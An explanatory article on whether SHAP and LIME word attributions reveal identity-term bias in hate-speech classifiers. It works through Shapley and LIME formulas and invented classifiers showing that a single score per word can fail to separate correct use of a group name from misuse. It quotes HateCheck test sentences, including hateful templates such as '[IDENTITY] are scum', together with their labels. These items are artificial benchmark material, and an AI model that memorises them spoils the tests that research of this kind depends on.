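# Do SHAP and LIME reveal identity-term bias in text classifiers? Attribution scores compared with error rates

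## What does it mean for a text classifier to be biased about identity words?

A hate-speech classifier is a program that estimates how likely it is that a text attacks people for belonging to a social group. Online platforms use these classifiers to remove posts or queue them for human moderators, and social scientists use them to count hateful posts in collections too large to read. Some of these classifiers label even a friendly sentence about gay people or Muslims as hateful because it names the group. Words that name a social group, such as "women" or "Muslims", are called identity terms, and this well-known fault is called identity-term bias.

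People look for identity-term bias in two ways. They can run harmless sentences that contain identity terms through the classifier and count how many it flags. Or they can take a single sentence and use a popular method such as SHAP or LIME to compute each word's attribution, a number for how much that word contributed to the classifier's output. A large attribution on "Muslims" may be evidence of bias, depending on how bias is defined, because group names are supposed to matter in identifying hate speech.

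### How a classifier comes to react to a name

Most classifiers give a text a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimated probability that the text is hateful. The text is flagged if its score is at or above a threshold, which differs between operators. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inferred from the outputs of two commercial moderation services that Mistral's flags a text above 0.629 and OpenAI's above roughly 0.40. A text that scored 0.5 on both would therefore be flagged by OpenAI's service but not by Mistral's.

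The classifier learns to score texts from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers collect thousands of texts, pay people to label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its scores fit the labels. Any word that occurs more often in hateful texts than elsewhere helps with the fit, even if the word itself isn't hostile. Group names often occur more in hateful texts because people who abuse a group tend to name it.

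Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) gave the first clear demonstration of this bias in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a classifier for toxic comments, defined as those rude enough to make people leave a discussion. This category is wider than hate speech. They trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

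The percentages for "gay", which occurred in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, understate how lopsided the data were. In a held-out sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation for "atheist", which occurred in 0.09% of toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments, gives about 9%, close to the average. A classifier that raises its toxicity score whenever "gay" occurs will therefore be right more often than not on this data. It would need many harmless examples containing the word to learn to separate it from the insults around it.

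An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the problem, because the test comments come from the same lopsided source as the training data. The Jigsaw classifier did very well on such a test, with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one) of 0.960. Dixon and colleagues therefore built a templated test suite, a set of short sentences made by filling slots such as [IDENTITY] in hand-written templates, each with a known correct label. For example, "I am [IDENTITY]" is non-toxic whatever the term, and "I hate all [IDENTITY]" is toxic. The suite had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, which let them compare the classifier's errors term by term.

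They also tested whether imbalance in the training data caused the bias. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, so that the most affected identity terms would occur in toxic and non-toxic text in the normal proportion. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They trained a control classifier with the same number of randomly chosen article passages. They measured bias by adding up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The balanced data cut that sum by 29%, while the random passages raised it slightly. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.959). So the imbalance was a cause of the bias, though most of the measured bias remained.

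*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) described the same pattern, citing toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic.

Bias in this sense is a property of the classifier, but the harm it does depends on how the classifier is used. Dixon and colleagues described a website that deletes every comment scoring above the threshold, which makes it hard to discuss anything where the word "gay" comes up naturally. If the website instead moves high-scoring comments to the front of a review queue, comments with "gay" may appear sooner than others, putting people whose comments don't contain the word at a disadvantage.

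### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A classifier can misuse identity terms in two ways, which are easier to explain once correct use is defined. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of that group. Its protected groups follow anti-discrimination law and are based on race, religion, sex, disability, sexual orientation and several other characteristics. Under this definition, a text is hate speech only if it is hostile and its target is protected.

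An identity term should matter a good deal to a hate speech classifier. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) compares "I hate women", which is hate speech, with "I hate oranges", which is not. In the paper's terms, the word "women" should be necessary for the hate speech label, so replacing it with a fruit should change the label. But the word should be far from sufficient, because people often mention women without hating anyone.

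An over-sensitive classifier flags a text because it contains an identity term, whatever the text says about the group, so it flags "I love Muslims". An under-sensitive classifier gives too little weight to the identity term. It flags hostile wording whether or not it targets a protected group, so it flags "I really can't stand cauliflower". Both faults make a classifier flag texts that are not hate speech. Under-sensitivity is therefore different from missing hate speech, which *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) calls under-moderation.

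A classifier that flags "I hate Muslims" because of the word "Muslims" is faulty, and so is one that flags it because of "hate", but both give the right answer. A sound classifier flags the sentence for the combination of the two words. We can distinguish the three only by testing them on sentences that contain one word without the other.

Whether a behaviour is a fault also depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Many datasets have labels for abuse in general, which doesn't need a protected target. For example, "You make me sick" is abusive no matter who it is addressed to. A classifier for general abuse should therefore depend less on identity terms than a classifier for hate speech, and it works as intended when it flags insults to private individuals. Flagging the cauliflower example is still an error, and over-sensitivity is a fault in both kinds of classifier.

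### HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, the most widely used set of test sentences for separating these cases. They started with 59 abilities that a hate-speech classifier might need, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of online hate themselves. The researchers kept the abilities they could test with a single English sentence and an undisputed label. They excluded humor, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

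That left 29 tests, which the team calls functions and labels F1 to F29. Eighteen contain hateful sentences and eleven contain non-hateful ones. The team wrote each non-hateful sentence as a close contrast to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with an [IDENTITY] slot. The team filled the slot with each of seven groups, so every group gets the same template sentences. The groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

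Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, five to each sentence. For 22 of the 3,901 sentences, fewer than four annotators agreed with the label. The team dropped these and every other sentence from the same templates, 173 in all, leaving 3,728. Agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), which is unusual in hate-speech research and results from the choice of clear-cut cases. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) later extended the design to ten more languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extended it to languages of Southeast Asia.

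Eight of the 29 functions directly concern identity terms. F1 to F3 contain explicit hate. F18 and F19 mention a group in a neutral or positive way, to test for over-sensitivity. F22 to F24 direct hostile words at objects, individuals and groups without legal protection, such as artists or capitalists, to test for under-sensitivity. The table shows the share of sentences that three classifiers flagged as hateful in Röttger and colleagues' tests. One is BERT, a general-purpose language model, further trained on 24,783 labeled tweets. The other two are commercial products: Perspective, from Jigsaw, with the threshold at 50%, and SiftNinja, from Two Hat.

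| Function | Example | Correct label | Sentences | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Strong negative emotion | "I hate [IDENTITY]." | hateful | 140 | 89% | 99% | 8% |
| F2 Very negative description | "[IDENTITY] are disgusting." | hateful | 140 | 89% | 96% | 0% |
| F3 Dehumanization | "[IDENTITY] are scum." | hateful | 140 | 91% | 99% | 10% |
| F18 Neutral mention | "I live with two [IDENTITY]." | not hateful | 126 | 79% | 16% | 0% |
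| F19 Positive mention | "I love [IDENTITY]." | not hateful | 189 | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| F22 Abuse of objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | not hateful | 65 | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| F23 Abuse of individuals | "You make me sick." | not hateful | 65 | 72% | 15% | 0% |
| F24 Abuse of non-protected groups | "Artists are parasites to our society." | not hateful | 62 | 65% | 37% | 2% |

The BERT classifier flagged almost four in five harmless mentions of a group, and it also flagged most insults to individuals. A single classifier can therefore be both over-sensitive and under-sensitive. The cauliflower sentence is the clearest illustration of these errors but represents the rarest kind, since classifiers seldom flagged hostile words about things but often flagged hostile words about people. SiftNinja looks perfect on the harmless sentences only because it flagged almost nothing, and it also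 missed nine in ten or more of the explicitly hateful sentences. Low error on F18 and F19 is a good result only when detection on F1 to F3 is high.

These results are several years old, and classifiers have changed unevenly since then. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they still frequently rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on positive sentences about groups. Most gave average scores below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1.

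One can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is hate speech, and the answer depends partly on how the question defines the term. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested different definitions on three such models and found that the choice affected performance, though not in the same way for every model. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models, each with more than 95% accuracy on HateCheck when averaged across the hateful and non-hateful sentences. Differences between groups in how often the models wrongly flagged sentences largely disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group named. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or other unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". These errors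 can be described as under-sensitivity or as the result of a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's. Strong over-sensitivity is now mainly a problem of smaller classifiers trained on labeled posts and of some commercial services.

### A false-positive rate by hand

The usual summary of such tests is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that a classifier wrongly flags:

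false-positive rate = harmless sentences flagged / all harmless sentences

"Harmless" here means only that the sentence is not hate speech. F23 includes the threat "I will hurt you", which does not target a protected group.

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers and ran them on the HateCheck sentences about women and about Muslims. Each group has 45 harmless sentences, 18 neutral (F18) and 27 positive (F19). One classifier, trained on tweets labeled for hate speech, flagged 35 of the 45 sentences about Muslims, a false-positive rate of 0.78. It flagged one of the 45 when the same sentences were about women, a rate of 0.02. Since the two sets differ only in the group named, the gap must come from the identity term.

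With so few sentences, each one changes the rate by about two percentage points, and the rate also depends on the threshold and the choice of templates. But a gap between 1 and 35 is far too large to be due to one or two sentences. Classifiers differ from each other just as much. Another of the six flagged only 10 of the 45 sentences about Muslims, a rate of 0.22.

Anyone who publishes or buys one of these classifiers would want to know which kind they have. The templated sentences show this directly, but someone has to write them for every language and group. SHAP and LIME run on any available text, which is a large part of their appeal as a check for bias. But they can check for bias only if the scores they assign to "Muslims" reflect how the classifier treats the word. If two classifiers differ this much in how often they flag harmless sentences about a group, do their attributions differ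 too?

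## How do SHAP and LIME give each word a score?

SHAP and LIME both take words out of a text and record how the classifier's output changes. Neither needs access to the classifier's weights, so people can use them on any classifier that returns a score, including a commercial moderation service. They differ mainly in how they turn the recorded outputs into one score per word.

### Shapley values

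SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied it to classifiers in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The words of the text are the players, and the classifier's output is the payoff.

Take a text of two words, "hate Muslims", and an invented classifier. Its output is 0.05 with no words, 0.30 with "hate" alone, 0.60 with "Muslims" alone and 0.95 with both. What a word adds depends on whether the other word is already there, so the Shapley value averages over both orders in which the words could arrive:

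| Order | Added by "hate" | Added by "Muslims" |
|---|---|---|
| "hate" first | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 |
| "Muslims" first | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.60 |

"Muslims" therefore gets 0.60 and "hate" gets 0.30. Occlusion, a simpler method that removes one word at a time from the full text, would give them 0.65 and 0.35. Those scores add up to 1.00, but the two words together raise the output by only 0.90.

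For a text of n words, the score of word i is:

score(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S is any set of the other words, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of words in it. f(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when word i is added to them. The first bracket is the weight given to that change, which is the share of all possible word orders in which the words in S, and no others, come before word i. For "Muslims" in "I hate Muslims", the change from adding the word to an empty text has a weight of 1/3, as does the change from adding it to "I hate". The changes from adding it to "I" alone and to "hate" alone have weights of 1/6 each.

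The scores always sum to the output on the full text minus the output with no words, called the baseline. In the two-word case, 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.95 − 0.05. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Their second property, missingness, means that a word that isn't in the text gets a score of zero, so we can learn about the attribution on "Muslims" only from texts that contain the word. Their third, consistency, means that if adding a word raises classifier B's output at least as much as classifier A's, whatever other words are present, then B's score for the word can't be lower than A's. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per word, only Shapley values have all three properties.

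Consistency is of limited use in a bias check because its condition is strict. If "Muslims" changes one classifier's output more than another's next to friendly words, but less next to hostile words, consistency doesn't determine which classifier gives the word the higher score.

The scores also depend on the unit of the classifier's output. A probability can't go above 1, so adding a word to a text that already scores as hateful can raise it only a little. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial from the makers of the SHAP software library, therefore recommends converting probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the two-word case, this changes the scores to 3.57 for "Muslims" and 2.32 for "hate". With the same classifier, "Muslims" has twice the score of "hate" in probabilities but only about one and a half times its score in log-odds.

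### What it means for a word to be absent

The formula calls for outputs on texts with missing words, but a classifier can only score a text that someone gives it. The user has to decide what a text looks like when a word is "absent". There are several options:

- Delete the word. "I live with two Muslims" becomes "I live with two", which is a fragment that the classifier may never have met in training.
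- Mask it, which means putting a placeholder where the word was. Many classifiers built on BERT have a suitable placeholder, because BERT learned language partly by guessing hidden words.
- Replace it with other words, preferably many different ones, and average the outputs.

Lundberg and Lee's definition is closest to replacing the missing words. It averages the classifier's output over everything that could fill the gaps, given the words that remain. For text, this would require a supply of plausible fillings, so the SHAP library uses a simpler method. By default, it fills the gaps with the classifier's own mask placeholder, or an ellipsis if there is none, and runs the classifier on that single masked text without averaging.

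The method used to hide words can greatly affect their scores. In the sentiment tutorial, a classifier gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16 for being positive. When mask placeholders hide "like this", the log-odds fall to 0.60, a probability of about 65%. When a single ellipsis hides the same words, the log-odds fall only to 4.22, a probability of about 99%. So the two words together contribute 4.56 when hidden by mask placeholders, but 0.94 when hidden by an ellipsis.

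The baseline also depends on this choice, because it is the classifier's output on a text with every word hidden. For two movie reviews in the same tutorial, the baseline probabilities of a positive review were 0.437 and 0.461, and the outputs on the actual reviews were 0.924 and 0.982. The word scores account for the difference in each case. A hate-speech classifier's SHAP scores are likewise measured from its output on a row of placeholders.

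Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds separately for each definition of a word's absence, so deletion and masking each have their own set of correct Shapley values for the same sentence. The result does not show which definition is right.

### Two ways to estimate the scores

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets of words, and the exact formula requires the classifier's output on every one. That means 4 outputs for two words and more than a billion for a 30-word post. Classifiers also split text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, so the number of outputs is usually higher. In practice, SHAP estimates the scores from far fewer outputs.

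KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, draws a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs. The model predicts the output as the baseline plus one coefficient for each word present. A subset with k of the n words gets this weight in the fit:

weight = (n − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size k) × k × (n − k) ]

Very small and nearly complete subsets get the most weight. In a text of 15 words, a subset of one word has about 1,700 times the weight of a subset of seven. The empty and the full text have infinite weight, so the model must match the classifier exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all subsets included, the model's coefficients are the Shapley values.

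In the two-word case, the coefficients must sum to 0.90 because the model has to match 0.05 and 0.95 exactly. The outputs on the single words would give 0.25 for "hate" and 0.55 for "Muslims", which sum to only 0.80. The least-squares fit splits the missing 0.10 equally between them, giving 0.30 and 0.60 as before.

By default, the SHAP library's KernelSHAP runs the classifier 2,048 times plus two more for each feature, or 2,108 times for a 30-word text. Since version 0.47.0, it has also kept only ten features by default. In a long post, an identity term outside the top ten would therefore get a score of zero, even if it slightly changes the classifier's output.

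The SHAP library's PartitionExplainer instead arranges the tokens of a text in a tree, scores groups of neighboring tokens, and divides each group's score among its members. Suppose the tree for "I really hate Muslims" first splits the sentence into "I really" and "hate Muslims". The method scores these halves in the same way as the two words above. It then splits each half while keeping the other half wholly present or absent. To score "Muslims", it adds the word to an empty text, to "hate", to "I really" and to "I really hate". The full Shapley formula would also add it to "I", "really", "I hate" and "really hate".

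Game theorists call the resulting scores Owen values. According to SHAP's documentation, the computation needed to find them exactly grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, whereas exact KernelSHAP's grows exponentially. Owen values equal Shapley values for a linear classifier but can differ for other classifiers, because the tree leaves out many of the combinations.

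SHAP uses the grouped variant by default for text. Its main function, Explainer, has an "auto" setting that picks the algorithm, and in the sentiment tutorial it picks PartitionExplainer. According to an older SHAP tutorial, *Partition explainer*, this is the default for text and images only. The text-explanation toolkit ferret also uses it by default. If a paper reports "SHAP values" for a hate-speech classifier without naming the estimator, they may therefore be Owen values, and two papers that both used SHAP may have computed different quantities.

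If the grouped variant reaches its limit on classifier runs before it has split every group, each remaining group keeps a joint score. In one of the tutorial's movie reviews, the word "good" occurs twice. One occurrence has its own score of 1.42 in log-odds, while the other belongs to the chunk "it is to good", whose four tokens share a score of 1.45. An identity term in a long post can also end up sharing a score with its neighbors.

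### LIME on one sentence

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is based on the idea that a complicated classifier may behave almost like a simple linear one on texts very similar to the one being explained. LIME makes such texts by deleting words from the original, then fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions on them. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model.

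Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard LIME software does with a text. For "I live with two Muslims", one of HateCheck's harmless sentences, the steps are:

1. Draw how many words to delete. Each number from 1 to 5 is equally likely. Say the draw is 2.
2. Pick that many words at random and delete them. If the picks are "live" and "two", the text becomes "I with Muslims".
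3. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record its output.
4. Give this output a weight that is larger the closer the shortened text is to the original.
5. Repeat until there are 5,000 shortened texts, then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present.

The weight depends on the cosine distance D between two lists of numbers. The list for the original sentence has a 1 for every word, and the list for the shortened text has a 1 for each word that is left and a 0 for each deleted word. The distance depends only on how many words are left:

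D = 1 − √(words left / words in the original)

weight = exp( −D² / (2ν²) )

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls as words disappear. Its default is 25 in the software, which corresponds to 0.25 in the formula because the software multiplies distances by 100. For the five-word sentence, the default gives these weights:

| Words deleted | Words left | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.91 |
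| 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The last step uses ridge regression. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

sum of [ weight × (classifier's output − linear model's output)² ] + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

The λ term pulls the coefficients slightly toward zero. By default, λ is 1, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible compared with 5,000 samples when the text has a few dozen distinct words. The coefficient for "Muslims" is LIME's attribution for that word.

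KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model but with different weights. It gives the lone word "Muslims" as much weight as the sentence with one word missing, whereas LIME gives the lone word about a tenth as much weight as that sentence. LIME's scores therefore mostly reflect how the output changes when a few words are missing from the sentence. Lundberg and Lee criticized LIME's weights as a rule of thumb. With those weights, the regression does not produce Shapley values, and the scores may not sum to the output minus the baseline.

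LIME's standard text version deletes all occurrences of a repeated word at once and gives the word one score, while SHAP scores each occurrence separately, as with "good" in the movie review. If a post says "Muslims" three times, someone comparing the methods has to decide whether to add SHAP's three scores.

Like "SHAP", "default LIME" can mean several things. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the original software, keeps the 5,000 samples and the bandwidth of 25 and reports at most ten words. According to LIME's documentation, if the user asks for more than six words, the software usually fits a model with all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. For six or fewer, it adds words to the model one at a time. Other libraries change the method itself. By default, ferret masks words instead of deleting them, and Interpreto uses 100 altered texts instead of 5,000.

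### What theory says about LIME's scores

LIME draws its shortened texts at random, so two runs on the same sentence can give different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of samples grows, the scores converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings.

Their theorem requires an enormous number of samples, which grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and rises very fast as the bandwidth shrinks. But this is a worst-case guarantee, and the default 5,000 samples worked much better in their experiments than it suggests. They ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, using a simple rule as the classifier, and the scores matched the predicted values well.

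They also worked out a formula for the fixed values. It is complicated in general, but easy to interpret for long texts and a very large bandwidth. In that case, a word's score is high if the classifier's average output on shortened texts that contain the word is well above the typical average for the other words. LIME's score therefore compares a word with the other words in the same text.

The fixed values are also linear in the classifier. If a classifier's output is the sum of two other classifiers' outputs, its LIME scores are the sums of their scores. The same is true of Shapley values, as the formula above shows. So the gap between two classifiers' scores for "Muslims" in a given sentence depends only on the gaps between their outputs on altered versions of that sentence. If the classifiers differ only on other kinds of sentences, comparing their scores for this one can't reveal the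 difference.

The simplest possible biased classifier outputs 1 whenever "Muslims" occurs and 0 otherwise. Once its coefficients have settled, LIME gives "Muslims" a score of exactly 1 and every other word 0. SHAP gives the same scores, because adding "Muslims" always raises the output by 1 and adding any other word changes nothing. Both methods would therefore fully expose this extreme over-sensitivity on "I live with two Muslims".

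The scores remain sensible when the rule is slightly more complex. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if "hate" and "Muslims" both occur. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives large positive scores to the words in such a rule and small ones to the rest. Their approximation for long texts gives each of the two words a LIME score of about one half, and the Shapley value of each is exactly one half. For a linear classifier, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to its weight in the classifier multiplied by its importance in the text.

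These guarantees apply only partly to BERT. Mardaoui and Garreau studied classifiers that read a text as a list of weighted word counts and, unlike BERT, ignore word order. The linearity carries over to BERT because it comes from the regression itself. But we cannot use the results for simple rules and linear classifiers to interpret a score on BERT, which follows no such simple rule. Those results also leave out LIME's selection of which words to report, which can change the scores of the remaining words. The theory shows that LIME passes some basic tests that a method for finding over-sensitivity should pass, but not whether one score per word is enough to tell a biased classifier from a sound one.

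### From one text to the whole classifier

Both methods explain one output on one text. A score of 0.60 for "Muslims" in "hate Muslims" applies only to that text, and the same word may get 0.10 in another. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME's linear model to be accurate near the text being explained, and they warned that words that matter there may not matter to the classifier in general, and vice versa.

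They nevertheless hoped that explanations of single outputs would help people judge whole classifiers. In one example that closely resembles identity-term bias, they trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a coincidence in the training data, much as the Jigsaw classifier did with "gay", and its accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal the problem.

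A single explanation can raise a suspicion like this but can't show how often the problem occurs. In the newsgroup case, the count of training posts showed how widespread the problem was. To cover more of a classifier's behavior, Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of texts for a person to inspect. The sentiment tutorial takes the more common approach of averaging SHAP scores, in this case over 20 movie reviews.

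Averaging a word's scores across texts requires choosing a type of average and a set of texts. If "Muslims" gets +0.30 in one text and −0.30 in another, the ordinary average is zero, while the average of the absolute values is 0.30. The ordinary average measures whether the word tends to push texts toward the hateful label, while the average of absolute values measures how much the word matters in either direction. Either average can also differ between a set of mostly hostile posts and a set of friendly ones.

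HateCheck lets users compare attribution scores and error rates on the same texts. For example, a user can average the attributions on "Muslims" over the 45 harmless sentences about Muslims and compare that average with the false-positive rate on those sentences. Computing the false-positive rate takes 45 runs of the classifier, while computing the average attribution takes 225,000 with LIME's default settings.

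## Can one score per word tell misuse of an identity term from correct use?

Nobody knows exactly how a real classifier uses the word "women", so nobody can say what score the word should get. We do know this for simple invented classifiers, so we can calculate their SHAP and LIME scores and check whether the scores differ between correct use and misuse. On a hateful sentence, a classifier that uses the word correctly and one that badly misuses it can get exactly the same SHAP scores.

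### Four classifiers that all flag "I hate women"

Suppose four classifiers output 1 (hateful) or 0 (not hateful), and look only at whether the words "hate" and "women" occur. All four correctly flag "I hate women". Two harmless sentences show how different they are:

| Classifier | Flags a text if it contains | "I love women" | "I hate pizza" | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both "hate" and "women" | not flagged | not flagged | none |
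| B | "women" | flagged | not flagged | over-sensitive |
| C | "hate" | not flagged | flagged | under-sensitive |
| D | either word | flagged | flagged | both |

A would be useless on real posts because it misses every insult that doesn't use the word "hate", but it classifies these three sentences correctly and for the right reason.

Suppose someone can't see the rules and runs SHAP on "I hate women" to check for bias. For A, adding "women" raises the output by 1 only if "hate" is already there. "Hate" comes first in half of all orders, so "women" scores 0.5. For D, adding "women" raises the output by 1 only if "hate" is not there yet, which is also true in half of all orders, so "women" scores 0.5 again.

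For LIME, Mardaoui and Garreau derived an exact formula for classifiers that output 1 when all the words on a list occur. With three words in the text and LIME's default bandwidth, it gives each of A's two words a score of 0.586. D's output equals B's plus C's minus A's, and LIME's scores add up in the same way, so "women" gets 1 + 0 − 0.586 = 0.414 under D. These are the values that LIME approaches with many samples:

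| Classifier | SHAP, "I" | SHAP, "hate" | SHAP, "women" | LIME, "I" | LIME, "hate" | LIME, "women" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Both methods identify B and C. But SHAP gives each word the same score under A, the only sound classifier, and D, which has both faults, so it can't distinguish them. LIME gives them different scores, but it scores "women" higher under A. Anyone who reads a high score on an identity term as a sign of bias would conclude that A is more biased than D.

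LIME gives "women" a higher score for A than for D because it gives most weight to texts with only one word missing. Removing "women" drops A's output to 0, while D's stays at 1. The gap is even wider in a five-word sentence with three words that the classifiers ignore, where the same formula gives 0.65 for A and 0.35 for D. The same sampling also gives "I" a score of −0.18, although A ignores that word, because the only shortened text that A flags is "hate women", where "I" is missing.

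The SHAP tie doesn't depend on the details of the setup. If the classifiers output 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1, "women" scores 0.45 under both A and D (2.94 in log-odds). The SHAP library's grouped variant gives the same result whether it splits the sentence after "I" or after "hate". Averaging over more sentences like "They hate women" doesn't break the tie either, because the two classifiers tie on each of them.

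### Necessity and sufficiency

A word can be important to a decision because it is necessary (changing the word would change the decision) or because it is sufficient (the word would bring about the decision whatever the other words were). Balkır and colleagues therefore score necessity and sufficiency separately. They take the definitions from research on causation, where researchers deliberately change one thing and see whether the outcome changes.

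Let c be a random variant of the text that we want to explain, and let f(c) be the classifier's decision on it. For the word "women" and the decision "hateful", the definitions are:

necessity = P( f(c with "women" replaced) = not hateful, given that c contains "women" and f(c) = hateful )

sufficiency = P( f(c with "women" put in) = hateful, given that c has another word in its place and f(c) = not hateful )

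Both values depend on which variants we allow. The simplest choice is to measure necessity on the original text alone, and sufficiency on texts where harmless words have replaced all the others. The four classifiers then get these values for "women":

| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

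No two classifiers have the same pair of values, and each pair corresponds directly to the verdicts on the two harmless sentences. "I hate pizza" replaces "women" in the original text, so if a classifier still flags it, "women" is not necessary for the flag. Low necessity therefore indicates under-sensitivity. "I love women" keeps "women" and changes the hostile part, so if a classifier flags it, "women" is sufficient for the flag. High sufficiency therefore indicates over-sensitivity.

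A different choice of variants changes the scores but not the conclusion. If half of the variants replace "hate", A has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.5, while D has a necessity of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 1. B and C keep their values, so all four pairs of scores still differ.

Calculating these values for real text requires plausible replacements. Balkır and colleagues use a language model that fills gaps with phrases of one to seven tokens. They first tried BERT, but it mostly proposed a few very common words. They trained the replacement model only on harmless posts. A model trained on all posts might add hateful words around "women", and the classifier would then flag the text because of those words. For "I hate [IDENTITY]", one variant the model produced was "This is a subreddit I hate."

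To save computing time, their estimates simplify the definitions by replacing several words at once and skipping the check of the condition on f(c), so a word that a classifier ignores can get a necessity score above zero. Under C, for example, replacing "women" and "hate" together changes the decision, and "women" gets part of the credit. Variants with fewer replaced words get more weight, which limits this error.

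### The Shapley value as an average of two effects

With two words that matter, the SHAP score of "women" is:

score = ½ × [ f("women") − f(no words) ] + ½ × [ f("hate women") − f("hate") ]

The first bracket is what "women" adds to the score on its own, and the second is how much the score drops when we remove "women" from the text. The formula averages over the two word orders, as in the earlier "hate Muslims" example. Words that the classifier ignores, such as "I", don't affect the result.

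For the four invented classifiers, what "women" adds on its own equals its sufficiency, and what the text loses without it equals its necessity. The SHAP score is the mean of the two, so A, with (1 + 0) / 2, ties with D, with (0 + 1) / 2. High necessity is usually correct for an identity term and high sufficiency is a fault, but the SHAP score combines them into one number.

LIME does almost the same with unequal weights. For the three-word sentence, its score for "women" is 0.41 times the effect of the word on its own plus 0.59 times the effect of removing it. This holds for any classifier that depends only on whether "hate" and "women" occur. LIME therefore gives more weight to necessity and scores A above D.

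Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 when the first input is 1, and otherwise 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second input. When both inputs are 1, fixing the first raises the expected output by 1/4 if the second is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if the second is known. The first input's SHAP score is the mean of these effects, which is zero. The second input scores 0.25, although changing it would not change the output.

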